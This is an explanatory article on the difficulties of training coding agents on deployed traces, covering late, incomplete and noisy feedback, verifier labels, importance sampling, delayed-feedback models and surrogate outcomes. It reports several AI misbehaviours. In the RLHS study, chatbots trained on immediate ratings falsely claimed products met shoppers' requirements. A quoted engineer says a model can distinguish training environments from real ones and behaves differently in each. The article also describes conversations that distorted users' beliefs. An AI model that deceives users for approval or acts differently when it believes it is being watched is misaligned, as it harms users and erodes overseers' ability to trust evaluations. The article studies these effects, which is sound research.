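# Learning from deployed AI agents: why the feedback is late, incomplete and noisy

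## What is a deployed agent trace, and how does a verifier's label differ?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It reads files, runs commands and acts on the results, often for dozens of steps before a person sees the outcome. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers usually prepare the tasks in advance, along with a program that marks each attempt right or wrong. Now that many people use agents for their daily work, companies can also train on stored records of that work. GitHub, for instance, announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train on interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, from users on the free and individual plans unless they opted out.

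A deployed agent's trace records what the agent saw, wrote and did, along with any reactions that followed. A trajectory is only the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task, which may span several sessions. Engineers often treat the two words as synonyms, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* does, but the difference matters once the reactions become training data. A verifier is the program, or sometimes another model, that marks an attempt as right or wrong.

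### One job over three sessions

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a company's billing module to a new payment service. In the first session, the agent reads the module, rewrites the code that charges cards, runs the existing tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it enters the main code. The next day, a reviewer comments that refunds still go through the old service. That comment starts a second session, in which the agent fixes the refunds and adds a test. In a third session, the agent resolves a conflict with someone else's changes, and the developer merges the pull request. Three weeks later, the month-end invoicing job runs on the new code for the first time. Some charges time out and the job retries them. The new service processes each retry as a new charge, so a few hundred customers pay twice.

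*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 363,624 tasks that developers gave to agents on GitHub's cloud platform, in 40,565 public repositories. The tasks average about 1.75 sessions. A session's log contains the prompt, the model's reasoning text, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the number of tokens used at each step. Sessions with a log average 45.6 tool calls, so the billing job, with three sessions, would produce roughly 137.

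After the first session, the trace contains a request, some forty-five actions and a passing test run, but no human judgement. The reviewer's comment adds the first judgement, and it concerns only refunds. In AgentLogs, 29.5% of sessions began with a comment on a pull request and another 12.8% with a review, so the prompt for one session is often a judgement of the previous one. The merge adds a second judgement, but it applies to the pull request as a whole. Richards and colleagues note, as a limitation of their data, that events on a pull request's timeline are not linked to particular sessions.

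The double charges appear in the payment service's records and in angry emails, but not in any trace. They become feedback on the agent's work only if somebody follows them back to the pull request and records the connection.

### The same job as a prepared task

Developers can also turn a finished job like this into an exercise. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this automatically. The pipeline splits a merged change into the fix and its tests, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and packs everything into a container with a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. It accepts the script only if the old code fails and the merged code passes. The script's result on a new attempt is a curated verifier label, and training with such labels as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

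The container lets a hundred attempts start from identical files, and each attempt is graded as soon as its tests finish. Anthropic's standard for the task itself is that two experts working separately should reach the same pass or fail verdict.

The billing job loses a good deal on the way in. The agent now faces a written request with no reviewer behind it, and the reviewer's complaint survives only as the refund test. The month-end fault disappears for a less obvious reason. The pipeline checked its script against the merged code, so the script has to pass that code, double charges included, and any new attempt that repeats the fault will get full marks. That is a false positive, a bad attempt marked good. (A false negative is a good attempt marked bad, and verifiers produce those too.)

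### From a label to a change in the model

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the parts of reinforcement learning for a coding agent, the model inside the code editor Cursor. The model is a policy, meaning it assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the task and everything that has happened so far. An attempt is a series of sampled actions and the tools' responses, and it receives a single number, the reward, at the end. Composer 2's reward covers correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice. For the billing exercise, we set the reward to 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

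A policy gradient method uses the reward to update the model's parameters. For each action in an attempt, the training program uses calculus to find the direction to adjust the parameters to make that action more probable. It multiplies that direction by a number for how good the attempt was, then sums the results over all actions and attempts. A positive number makes the actions more likely next time, and a negative one less likely.

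The raw reward is a poor choice for that number. A pass on a trivial task would push as hard as a pass on a very difficult one, and a failure, at zero, would not push at all. Trainers use the advantage instead, which measures how much better the attempt did than one would expect. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with something cheaper: sample several attempts at the same task and take their average as the expectation. With rᵢ for the reward of attempt i, the group-relative advantage is

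Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The baseline is the group's average reward. Say the model tries the billing exercise four times. Three attempts pass, and the fourth leaves refunds on the old service and fails, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and the failed one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. In the basic method, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so training makes the fourth attempt's correct work on card charges less likely along with its mistake about refunds. Working out which actions caused the result is the problem of credit assignment, which this method does not address.

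If all four attempts pass the tests, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true even if some or all of the attempts were wrong. For example, if four migrations all have the double-charging fault but pass the tests, the model gets no training signal from them to correct it.

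Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation because it can exaggerate small differences in reward. If all four attempts pass but the last gets a tiny penalty for length, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation, now only 0.0043, gives advantages of +0.58 for the first three attempts and −1.73 for the last, the same as if the last had broken the refunds. Without the division, the advantages are +0.0025 and −0.0075, which seems about right for a bit of extra length.

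All this arithmetic assumes that the data is on-policy, meaning that the attempts came from the same version of the model that the trainer is updating. When the data comes from a slightly older version, trainers correct for the difference using the ratio of an action's probability under the new version to its probability under the old one. If the old version took an action with probability 0.10 and the new one takes it with probability 0.15, the ratio is 1.5. The standard algorithm also clips this ratio. With a clip range of 0.2, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1.2. Trainers can generate fresh attempts on prepared tasks, but in deployment they get attempts from whichever version the users had. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing a new version of Cursor's model as often as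 every five hours, which keeps the users' data on-policy or close to it.

A deployed job also has no group of attempts to compare. The developer asked once and got one migration, and the mean of a single reward is that reward, so the advantage is zero however well the migration went. Deployed language systems had this problem before agents did. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) describes it in translation services and chatbots, where users judge only the one output they see. One remedy the paper gives is to subtract the running average of past rewards. This gives the billing job a baseline, but a crude one, because it compares a hard migration with the average job. Difficult work done fairly well can therefore score below easy work done carelessly.

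### What a deployment yields in place of a mark

Users seldom grade an agent. Developers mostly have to infer a judgement from what people did next, which is implicit feedback, or from what other systems reported. The signals fall into five kinds:

- Ratings, such as the thumbs up or down on GitHub's list of the data it may use.
- User replies. The Qwen Team treats a request to revert the work as an explicit rejection, the same request in new words as an implicit one, and a fresh requirement straight after the result as implicit approval. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, sort replies into corrections, rejections and failure reports, and count interruptions separately.
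- Kept and reverted edits. In the nearly 18,000 coding sessions of SWE-chat, all from developers who had opted in to logging, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the users' commits. Translation services have long used the same kind of evidence: Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* counts a user's correction as a negative signal and an unchanged copy as a positive one.
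- Tool and test output, such as compiler errors, failed commands and the repository's own tests. These need no person, but in deployment the agent may have written the tests itself.
- Business outcomes, such as refunds, cancelled subscriptions or the double charges at month end. Anthropic illustrates the difference between report and outcome with a flight-booking agent, which may end by announcing a booking when what counts is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

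| | Deployed trace | Prepared task with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task? | The user, who needed the work done | The developers, from jobs that a program can check |
| When does the label come? | Within seconds for a tool error, days for a merge, weeks for a billing fault | When the tests finish |
| What share of attempts gets one? | Only part, since many users move on without comment | All of them |
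| Can anyone repeat the attempt? | Engineers can sometimes restore the code, but not the user's side of the exchange | Yes, as often as they like, from the same starting state |
| What does the label measure? | What people or systems did after the work | Whether the final state passes the tests |

The columns overlap somewhat. A test run inside a deployed session is a kind of verifier, and the first two sessions of the billing job each had one. But it lacks a prepared verifier's checks, because nobody confirmed beforehand that those tests fail on bad code and pass on good code, or that they cover what the user wanted.

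### Why developers want the traces anyway

The prepared task looks better on most rows of that table, so the case for deployed data has to rest on the first and last rows. Jackson and colleagues base their case on the user. They grant that training in simulated environments "has worked very well", because a coding agent works on a computer and engineers can copy a computer closely. But the environment also includes the person who directs the agent and reacts to it, and they write that "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." One can train a model to play the user, but its errors then become part of the training, and using real users removes that source of error.

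Cursor has an obvious interest in this conclusion because its product collects the data, but other research supports its premise. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers, whose feedback was uniformly positive, while real people expressed proportionate dissatisfaction. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, including behaviour that the simulators made up. Pairing simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing the gap, so it may well shrink. But a simulated reviewer as agreeable as the τ-bench customers would probably have approved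 the first billing pull request, even though refunds were still on the old service.

The argument is weaker for the tasks themselves, because developers can copy real requests into prepared tasks. The Cursor Research Team built its internal benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. Its median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, and its median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. But the Qwen Team observes that researchers rewrite tasks to suit a verifier and discard those that are hard to check automatically, which leaves the training set biased towards work that is easy to mark. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor also says that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

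That leaves the reactions, which developers can store but cannot generate on demand. Even the prepared billing task depended partly on a reaction. It included the refund test, which the fourth attempt failed, because a reviewer had complained.

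## How late does feedback arrive, and what does the delay do?

In the fictional billing job, the reviewer's complaint about refunds took a day to arrive, and news of the double charges took three weeks. Researchers have measured an even wider range of delays in real jobs.

### From seconds to months

The fastest human signals arrive while the work is still under way. A developer accepts or ignores an autocomplete suggestion within seconds, and can stop an agent halfway through a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of turns last about 45 seconds or less. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

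Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users but give fewer step-by-step approvals. They interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. By default, users have to approve each action, which produces a judgement at every step. New users turn these approvals off in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with hundreds of sessions do so in over 40%.

Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's model receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most interactions are short. They expect users to leave future agents working in the background and return every few hours, or less often, to judge a complete outcome.

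Pull requests take longer, though how much longer depends heavily on the agent. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) measured the time from opening to merge or closure for 31,284 pull requests by five agents. The median for OpenAI's Codex was 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, which hardly leaves time for anyone to read the code. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) studied the same collection and found a mean of about 19 hours for Codex, so a minority of slow decisions accounts for most of the waiting. Both sets of figures leave out the 6.9% of pull requests that were still open, so they understate the wait.

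Faults in an agent's code can surface long after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged agent pull requests for 30 days and looked for later pull requests that fixed them. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 repositories over about a year and recorded which later commit, if any, changed each line.

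| Signal | Measured delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of a turn in Claude Code | Median about 45 seconds; 99.9th percentile over 45 minutes at its peak | Anthropic |
| User's reaction to an edit in Cursor | Within an hour | Jackson and colleagues |
| Merge or closure of a pull request, median | 1 minute (Codex), 54 minutes (Cursor), 2 hours (Claude Code), 9 hours (Devin), 13 hours (Copilot) | Watanabe and colleagues |
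| Merge or closure of a pull request, mean | 19 hours (Codex), over 80 hours (Devin and Copilot) | Nachuma and Zibran |
| Confirmed fix to a merged pull request | 4.5% get one within 30 days; half of that incidence falls in the first week | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Bug fix to a merged line | 4.0% of agent-written lines within 180 days, fastest in the first few weeks | Xia and Miller |

The merge times come from data collected in 2025, and reviewing habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, compared with only about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human pull requests. Merges that wait for a reviewer presumably take longer, so the shortest medians may be out of date. Studies also disagree about how agent pull requests compare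 with human ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent pull requests merge several times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind in Python projects, including how they were integrated, and found that most differences were small.

Late faults are also hard to link to the right job. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first looked for any later fix that touched the same files. This flagged 22.9% of the merges, but only about a fifth of those had a fix that concerned the earlier change. The line-level figures also depend heavily on how they are measured. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) re-ran five published designs on one dataset and found that a single measurement choice could change the result of each. Xia and Miller's finding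 that agent code needs more corrections depended on how commits were classified by purpose.

### A success that has not arrived looks like a failure

Advertising companies had to deal with late feedback long before agent developers did. They want to predict which advertisements will lead to a purchase. But as Chapelle notes in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), the purchase can happen as much as a month after the user sees the advertisement. In the meantime, the company can't tell whether a user who hasn't bought anything will do so later.

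Chapelle's remedy is to add a second model. One model predicts the probability p that a conversion will ever happen, and the other predicts how long it will take if it does. *Display advertising* (2017) describes this as a mixture model, since the cases without a purchase are a mixture of lost sales and late ones. If the delays are exponential with an average of m days, then t days after an agent finishes its tasks:

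share reported as successful = p × (1 − e^(−t/m))

share with no report = (1 − p) + p × e^(−t/m)

Suppose 60% of an agent's tasks succeed, reports of success take 3 days on average, and training starts after 1 day. By then, 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28%, of the successes have been reported, so only 0.6 × 0.28 = 17% of all tasks appear successful. Of every 100 tasks, 83 have no report, and these include 40 failures and 43 successes that will be reported later. A task with no report is thus slightly more likely to have succeeded than failed. If the company counts every task with no report as a failure, it mislabels 72% of the successes as failures.

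Suppose the company compares three versions of the agent, all with a true success rate of 60%. The oldest version's tasks finished 10 days ago, the middle one's 3 days ago, and the newest one's yesterday. Their apparent success rates are 58%, 38% and 17%. Even a perfect new version would score only 28% after a day, so if the company trusted these figures, it would keep going back to the older version.

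In reinforcement learning, the delay reduces all expected rewards in the same proportion if the traces all come from one version of the agent and are equally old, and every kind of success takes equally long to report. The average update still points in the right direction, but it is weaker and noisier. The delay is more harmful when some good work takes longer to confirm. Suppose a thorough migration succeeds 80% of the time and takes 10 days on average to confirm, while a quick patch succeeds 50% of the time and takes 6 hours on average. After a day, 8% of migrations and 49% of patches have been confirmed as successful, so training favours the patch.

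Mixing traces from different model versions in one batch causes a similar problem. There has been more time for successes in the older traces to be recorded, which raises the average reward. The new version's actions then score below that average, so the update pushes the model back towards the old version.

When the late feedback is negative, the newest version looks best instead. If a company counts every merge as a success until someone finds a fault, a week-old release will show only about half of the fixes it will need within 30 days. This effect may partly explain Xia and Miller's raw counts. At the end of their study, 75.8% of agent-written lines had survived unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines, but the agents' lines were newer. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which treats an unchanged line as unchanged *so far* (right-censored). After they also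 adjusted for project and file type, agent lines changed at 1.11 times the rate of human lines (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), which was not a significant difference.

The company can similarly correct the agent's 17% by dividing it by 28%, the share of successes that should have arrived, which gives 60% again. But the corrected estimate is much less precise, so the company needs about seven times as many tasks to measure the success rate as accurately as it could with complete results.

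The company also needs to know the delay. A version that succeeds only 30% of the time, with an average delay of 1.2 days, will also show 17% after a day. Older traces could separate the two cases, but a new version has none, so the company has to assume that its delays match those of earlier versions. That assumption fails if people give the new version longer jobs. Treating the delays as exponential is also a simplification, because delays in advertising data are often periodic, and code reviews probably follow working hours too.

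For a single case, Chapelle's rule is to count a missing conversion as a failure once the elapsed time exceeds the predicted delay, and to discard the case if it is too early to tell. The simplest alternative is to wait until all the outcomes are in. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that, in data from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of conversions arrived on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days for complete labels would leave the predictions badly out of date. Waiting also removes the most recent work from the data. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to drop 67 of their 130 Claude Code pull requests when they required a full 30 days of observation.

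### The label belongs to an older model

Advertisers can still learn from a month-old purchase because it shows what a customer did. An agent's result is harder to reuse because it came from a series of actions that the current model might no longer take. If a company releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, a label that takes 3 days to arrive is about a model roughly 14 versions old. Feedback about the double charges in the billing job would arrive about 100 versions late.

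The standard correction is importance sampling, which gives more weight to attempts that the new version would be more likely to make. The earlier example compared the old and new probabilities of one action. For a whole trajectory, one multiplies the ratios:

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything that came before it, and π is the probability of that action under each version. The probabilities of the tools' and users' responses cancel out if the tools and users still behave as they did. The company can compute w only if it stored the old probabilities or kept the old model.

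Under the old version, w averages 1, and the average of w times the reward is an unbiased estimate of how well the new version would do, as long as the old version sometimes took every action the new one might take. Importance sampling can work on real people's data. In *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning*, Mandel (2017) used it on stored data to compare policies for an educational game, and reports that student achievement improved by over 30%.

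The trouble is that the weights spread out as trajectories get longer. If the ratios at each step are independent, with an average of 1 and a variance of v, then after T steps

variance of w = (1 + v)^T − 1

Suppose the old model chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.55. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, so v is 0.01. If the new probability is 0.60, v is 0.04. A common rule of thumb divides the number of attempts by 1 plus the variance of w to estimate how many fresh attempts they are worth. For 1,000 old attempts:

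| Actions per attempt | New probability 0.55 | New probability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 962 |
| 45, about one session | 639 | 171 |
| 137, about the whole billing job | 256 | 5 |

In the bottom right case, half of the attempts have a weight of 0.05 or less, and a handful of others determine the result. Real versions take many of the same actions, so the example overstates the problem in that respect. But it also understates the problem by counting each tool call as one choice, when the model writes the call as a string of tokens, each with its own ratio.

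Standard training algorithms avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio. This keeps the weights manageable but introduces a bias, because the new version might never have reached that point in the task. Clipping then limits the ratios further. With a clip range of 0.2, a token contributes

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

to the objective, where r is its ratio and A its advantage. For a good attempt, this gives the cut-off at 1.2 mentioned earlier. For a bad attempt, the token stops affecting the update once r falls below 0.8, because the model has already moved away from that choice.

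If we treat the faulty retry code in the billing job as a single choice for simplicity, the old version of the model wrote it with probability 0.10. Three weeks later, the attempt gets an advantage of −1. If the current model's probability is 0.05, r is 0.5 and the late label changes nothing, which seems reasonable. If the probability has risen to 0.30, r is 3 and the token counts three times as much as it would in fresh data, because clipping does not limit a rising ratio when the advantage is negative. Here the update correctly lowers the probability of the faulty code, but a wrong label would get the same triple weight.

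Clipping therefore reduces some of the damage from stale data, but as the versions drift apart, more tokens fall outside the range and the model learns nothing from them. Jackson and colleagues write that their objective is noisy and needs large batches even when the data is on-policy. They expect older data to make training harder and to raise the risk of pushing behaviours beyond the point where they help. They give no measurements of either effect, so this is their judgement as practitioners, though it is consistent with the arithmetic.

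Asynchronous training on prepared tasks also produces stale data. Some machines generate attempts while others update the model, so an attempt may be a few updates old by the time the trainer uses it. But there developers can limit the lag, discard older attempts and generate new ones. They can't do this with the billing job, because the complaint about double charges applies to one attempt from three weeks ago. They can instead turn the complaint into a test for repeated charges, add it to the prepared version of the task and let the current model try again. The new attempts are on-policy, but writing the test takes engineering work.

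### Mistakes continue while the learner waits

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 jobs a day, and a new version introduces a billing fault in 1% of them. If customers first notice after 21 days, the agent will already have produced 2,100 faulty jobs. No learning algorithm could have used complaints to prevent them, because no customer had complained yet.

Researchers in online learning theory study the harm from delayed feedback in a simplified setting called a bandit problem. A learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and sees only the result of the action it took. Its regret is the total reward from always taking the best action minus the reward it actually collected. Researchers work out how much delay adds to this regret.

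If each action has a fixed success rate, the answer is fairly reassuring. Take any algorithm designed for immediate results and put a queue of stored results between it and the users. When the algorithm asks for an action, the queue supplies a stored result for that action if it has one. If not, the system keeps taking the action with real users until a result arrives, and stores any surplus for later. The algorithm then learns exactly as it would without delay. The only extra cost comes from surplus attempts at inferior actions, which can't exceed the number of results outstanding at once. For two actions,

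regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + D × Δ

where D is the largest number of outstanding results and Δ is the difference between the success rates. In the billing example, D is 21 × 10,000 = 210,000 and Δ is 0.01, which gives the same 2,100 faulty jobs. The company pays this cost once, however long it goes on using the agent.

The bound is worse if success rates can change arbitrarily from one decision to the next. Suppose every result arrives D decisions late. One can run D + 1 copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy has the result of its last decision before it makes another. But each copy makes only T/(D + 1) of the T decisions. If an algorithm's regret without delay grows in proportion to √T, the combined regret grows in proportion to √((D + 1)T). A delay of 99 decisions therefore multiplies the bound by ten. Real use probably falls between the two settings, since users'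 jobs change over time but nobody picks them to defeat the agent.

In practice, the queue may also give thousands of users the same poor action while it waits for a result. Mandel developed an algorithm that can use other rules of thumb to choose actions during the wait and still keep a theoretical guarantee. It performed better on data from an educational game.

More seriously, the reassuring result assumes that every outcome eventually arrives, and that good and bad outcomes take equally long. Neither is true when only successes produce a report. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) addresses a problem of this kind in advertising, where a click is visible within seconds but a sale can take hours or days. It builds a bandit model on Chapelle's framework.

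The result also assumes that the actions stay the same. A company adds a new action with each version it releases, and if it releases every five hours, it may replace a version before most of that version's results arrive. If each release can introduce its own faults, the harm from delayed feedback can recur with every release. Consistent with this, Xia and Miller found that when the share of agent-written code in a repository was 10 percentage points higher at the end of a month, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and busy periods could raise both numbers.

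A company can reduce the damage by giving a new version to fewer users. If the new version handled only 5% of the jobs in the example, it would produce 105 faulty ones in three weeks instead of 2,100. But the company would also get a twentieth as many labels, so it would need longer to find out whether the new version was better.

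## Does an early reaction predict the later outcome?

When feedback is slow, developers usually measure something earlier and train on that instead. Jackson and colleagues, for example, compare versions of Cursor's model partly by how many of its edits persist and how many users send a dissatisfied reply. Statisticians call such an early measurement a surrogate. In the billing job, the obvious surrogate is the merge, which comes within days, but the company cares whether its customers pay the right amount at month end.

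### The condition for using a surrogate

A surrogate can replace the outcome if, once we know the surrogate, the agent's action has no further effect on the outcome. In symbols,

P(Y | A, S, X) = P(Y | S, X)

where A is the action, S is the surrogate, Y is the later outcome and X is whatever the company knew beforehand, such as the type of job. Everything the action does to the outcome has to show up in the surrogate first.

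A single measurement rarely captures that much, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several into a surrogate index. The company takes old jobs with known outcomes and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the early measurements. It then applies the model to the new version's jobs and uses the predictions in place of the missing outcomes, as *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. First, the company has to assign jobs to versions at random, or in a way that is as good as random once it accounts for X. Second, the condition above has to hold. Third, the early measurements have to relate to the outcome in the same way in the old and new jobs.

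Suppose the company builds an index for billing migrations using only whether each migration was merged. In its old records, 95% of merged migrations charged customers correctly at month end, and unmerged ones were useless. A new version of the agent writes tidier code, which reviewers like, but it often leaves out the check that stops a retry from charging a customer twice.

| | Old version | New version |
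|---|---|---|
| Migrations that reviewers merge | 80% | 90% |
| Merged migrations that charge correctly | 95% | 70% |
| Success according to the index | 76% | 85.5% |
| Actual success | 76% | 63% |

The index puts the new version almost 10 points ahead, but that version is actually 13 points worse. The condition fails because, even among merged migrations, the outcome depends on the version. A reviewer sees code that works when the payment service responds promptly, so the fault affects the month-end run but not the review. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where an action improves the surrogate but harms the outcome.

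*Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (2020) measures how much of an effect a surrogate captures by comparing treatments as if the surrogate had the same distribution under both. Here the surrogate is the merge. If reviewers had merged only 80% of the new version's migrations, its success rate would have been 56%, or 20 points below the old version's. The extra merges add 7 points, and the merge captures only that gain, not the 20-point loss.

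More early measurements would help. For example, a test that makes the payment service time out would catch the double charges on the first day. But the company has to think of timeouts before it can test for them.

A surrogate can also mislead when something else affects both the early reaction and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) analyses this problem. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are simple and half are hard. Users give a thumbs up to 90% of the simple jobs and 50% of the hard ones. Of the simple jobs, 95% turn out well, compared with 70% of the hard ones, whether or not they got a thumbs up. In the company's records, 86% of the jobs with a thumbs up turn out well, compared with 74% of the others. If a new version then gets a thumbs up on every job by writing friendlier summaries, the index will predict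 that success rises from 82.5% to 86%, even though the work is the same. If the company can measure difficulty, it can fix this by including difficulty in X.

The third assumption is also doubtful for coding agents. Human review of agent pull requests became much more common between mid-2025 and early 2026, so an index built on the earlier merges would treat later merges as the same signal even though they are different events.

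### What changed when raters saw the consequences first

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's responses, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge a response before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether this timing matters by training chatbots to advise shoppers.

Each conversation involved three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details. The shopper, played by a larger language model, had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. The shopper then chose what to buy and gave a preference between two chatbot services. In ordinary RLHF, it gave this preference straight after the conversation. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it gave the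 preference after seeing how the purchase had turned out.

Liang and colleagues also calculated the shopper's true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

As training on immediate preferences went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When training used hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction and utility both rose. The same contrast appeared when chatbots recommended restaurants and university courses.

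They then recruited 200 people to use the two kinds of shopping chatbot. The participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought something had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
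| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so they would give a company no reason to prefer either chatbot. Yet on average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. This violates the surrogate condition, because the outcome depends heavily on the chatbot even when the early rating is the same. Across individual purchases, a higher first rating went with higher true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

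Liang and colleagues argue that an early rating includes a prediction, which the chatbot can influence. If the chatbot exaggerates a product's features, the shopper expects a better result and gives a better rating. In hindsight training, a model simulates the result without seeing what the chatbot said about the products, so exaggerating doesn't improve the simulated result, though the simulation may still be wrong.

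The experiment made deception unusually easy because shoppers had no other source of information, whereas developers using a coding agent can at least read and run the code. It also used small models from 2023 and 2024, and the preferences used for training came from other language models. The same idea could still work for the billing job. The company could run a month of invoices against a simulated payment service that sometimes times out, then show the reviewer the resulting charges before asking for approval. This would reveal only the kinds of failure that the simulation includes.

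### Satisfied users and later regret

Evidence from real conversations supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average.

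The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to partners or relatives, and came back to say they regretted it. These users gave ratings well below average. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, and most of them still held the beliefs. So the ratings reflected harm mainly when the user had already noticed it.

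This comparison is limited because only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues could also detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation. Training on preferences doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. But that model was also trained for honesty and harmlessness, so it didn't measure user approval alone.

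People can also misjudge whether a tool has sped up their own work, even after doing the work themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. They predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, but afterwards the developers still believed that AI had made them faster. The tools were much weaker than current ones, so we can probably infer little about today's agents from the 19% slowdown.

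*Evolving with AI* (2026), a survey and log study, found better agreement between survey answers and logged activity. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had made them more productive. In the logs, AI users' typing increased by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. But typing measures activity rather than productivity, and some of the extra code may have needed fixing later.

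### Merged code that needed more work

Few confirmed fixes follow within 30 days of merging agent code, so most of it doesn't seem to need a quick repair. That count misses slower fixes and fixes in other files, however. A merge also seems to be weaker evidence of sound code when the author is an agent rather than a human. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for humans' (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Xia and Miller similarly found that corrective commits changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines, though this result depends on how one classifies the commits. Their estimate for reverts was 42% higher, but the interval runs from 43% lower to 254% higher, so it's hard to conclude anything from it.

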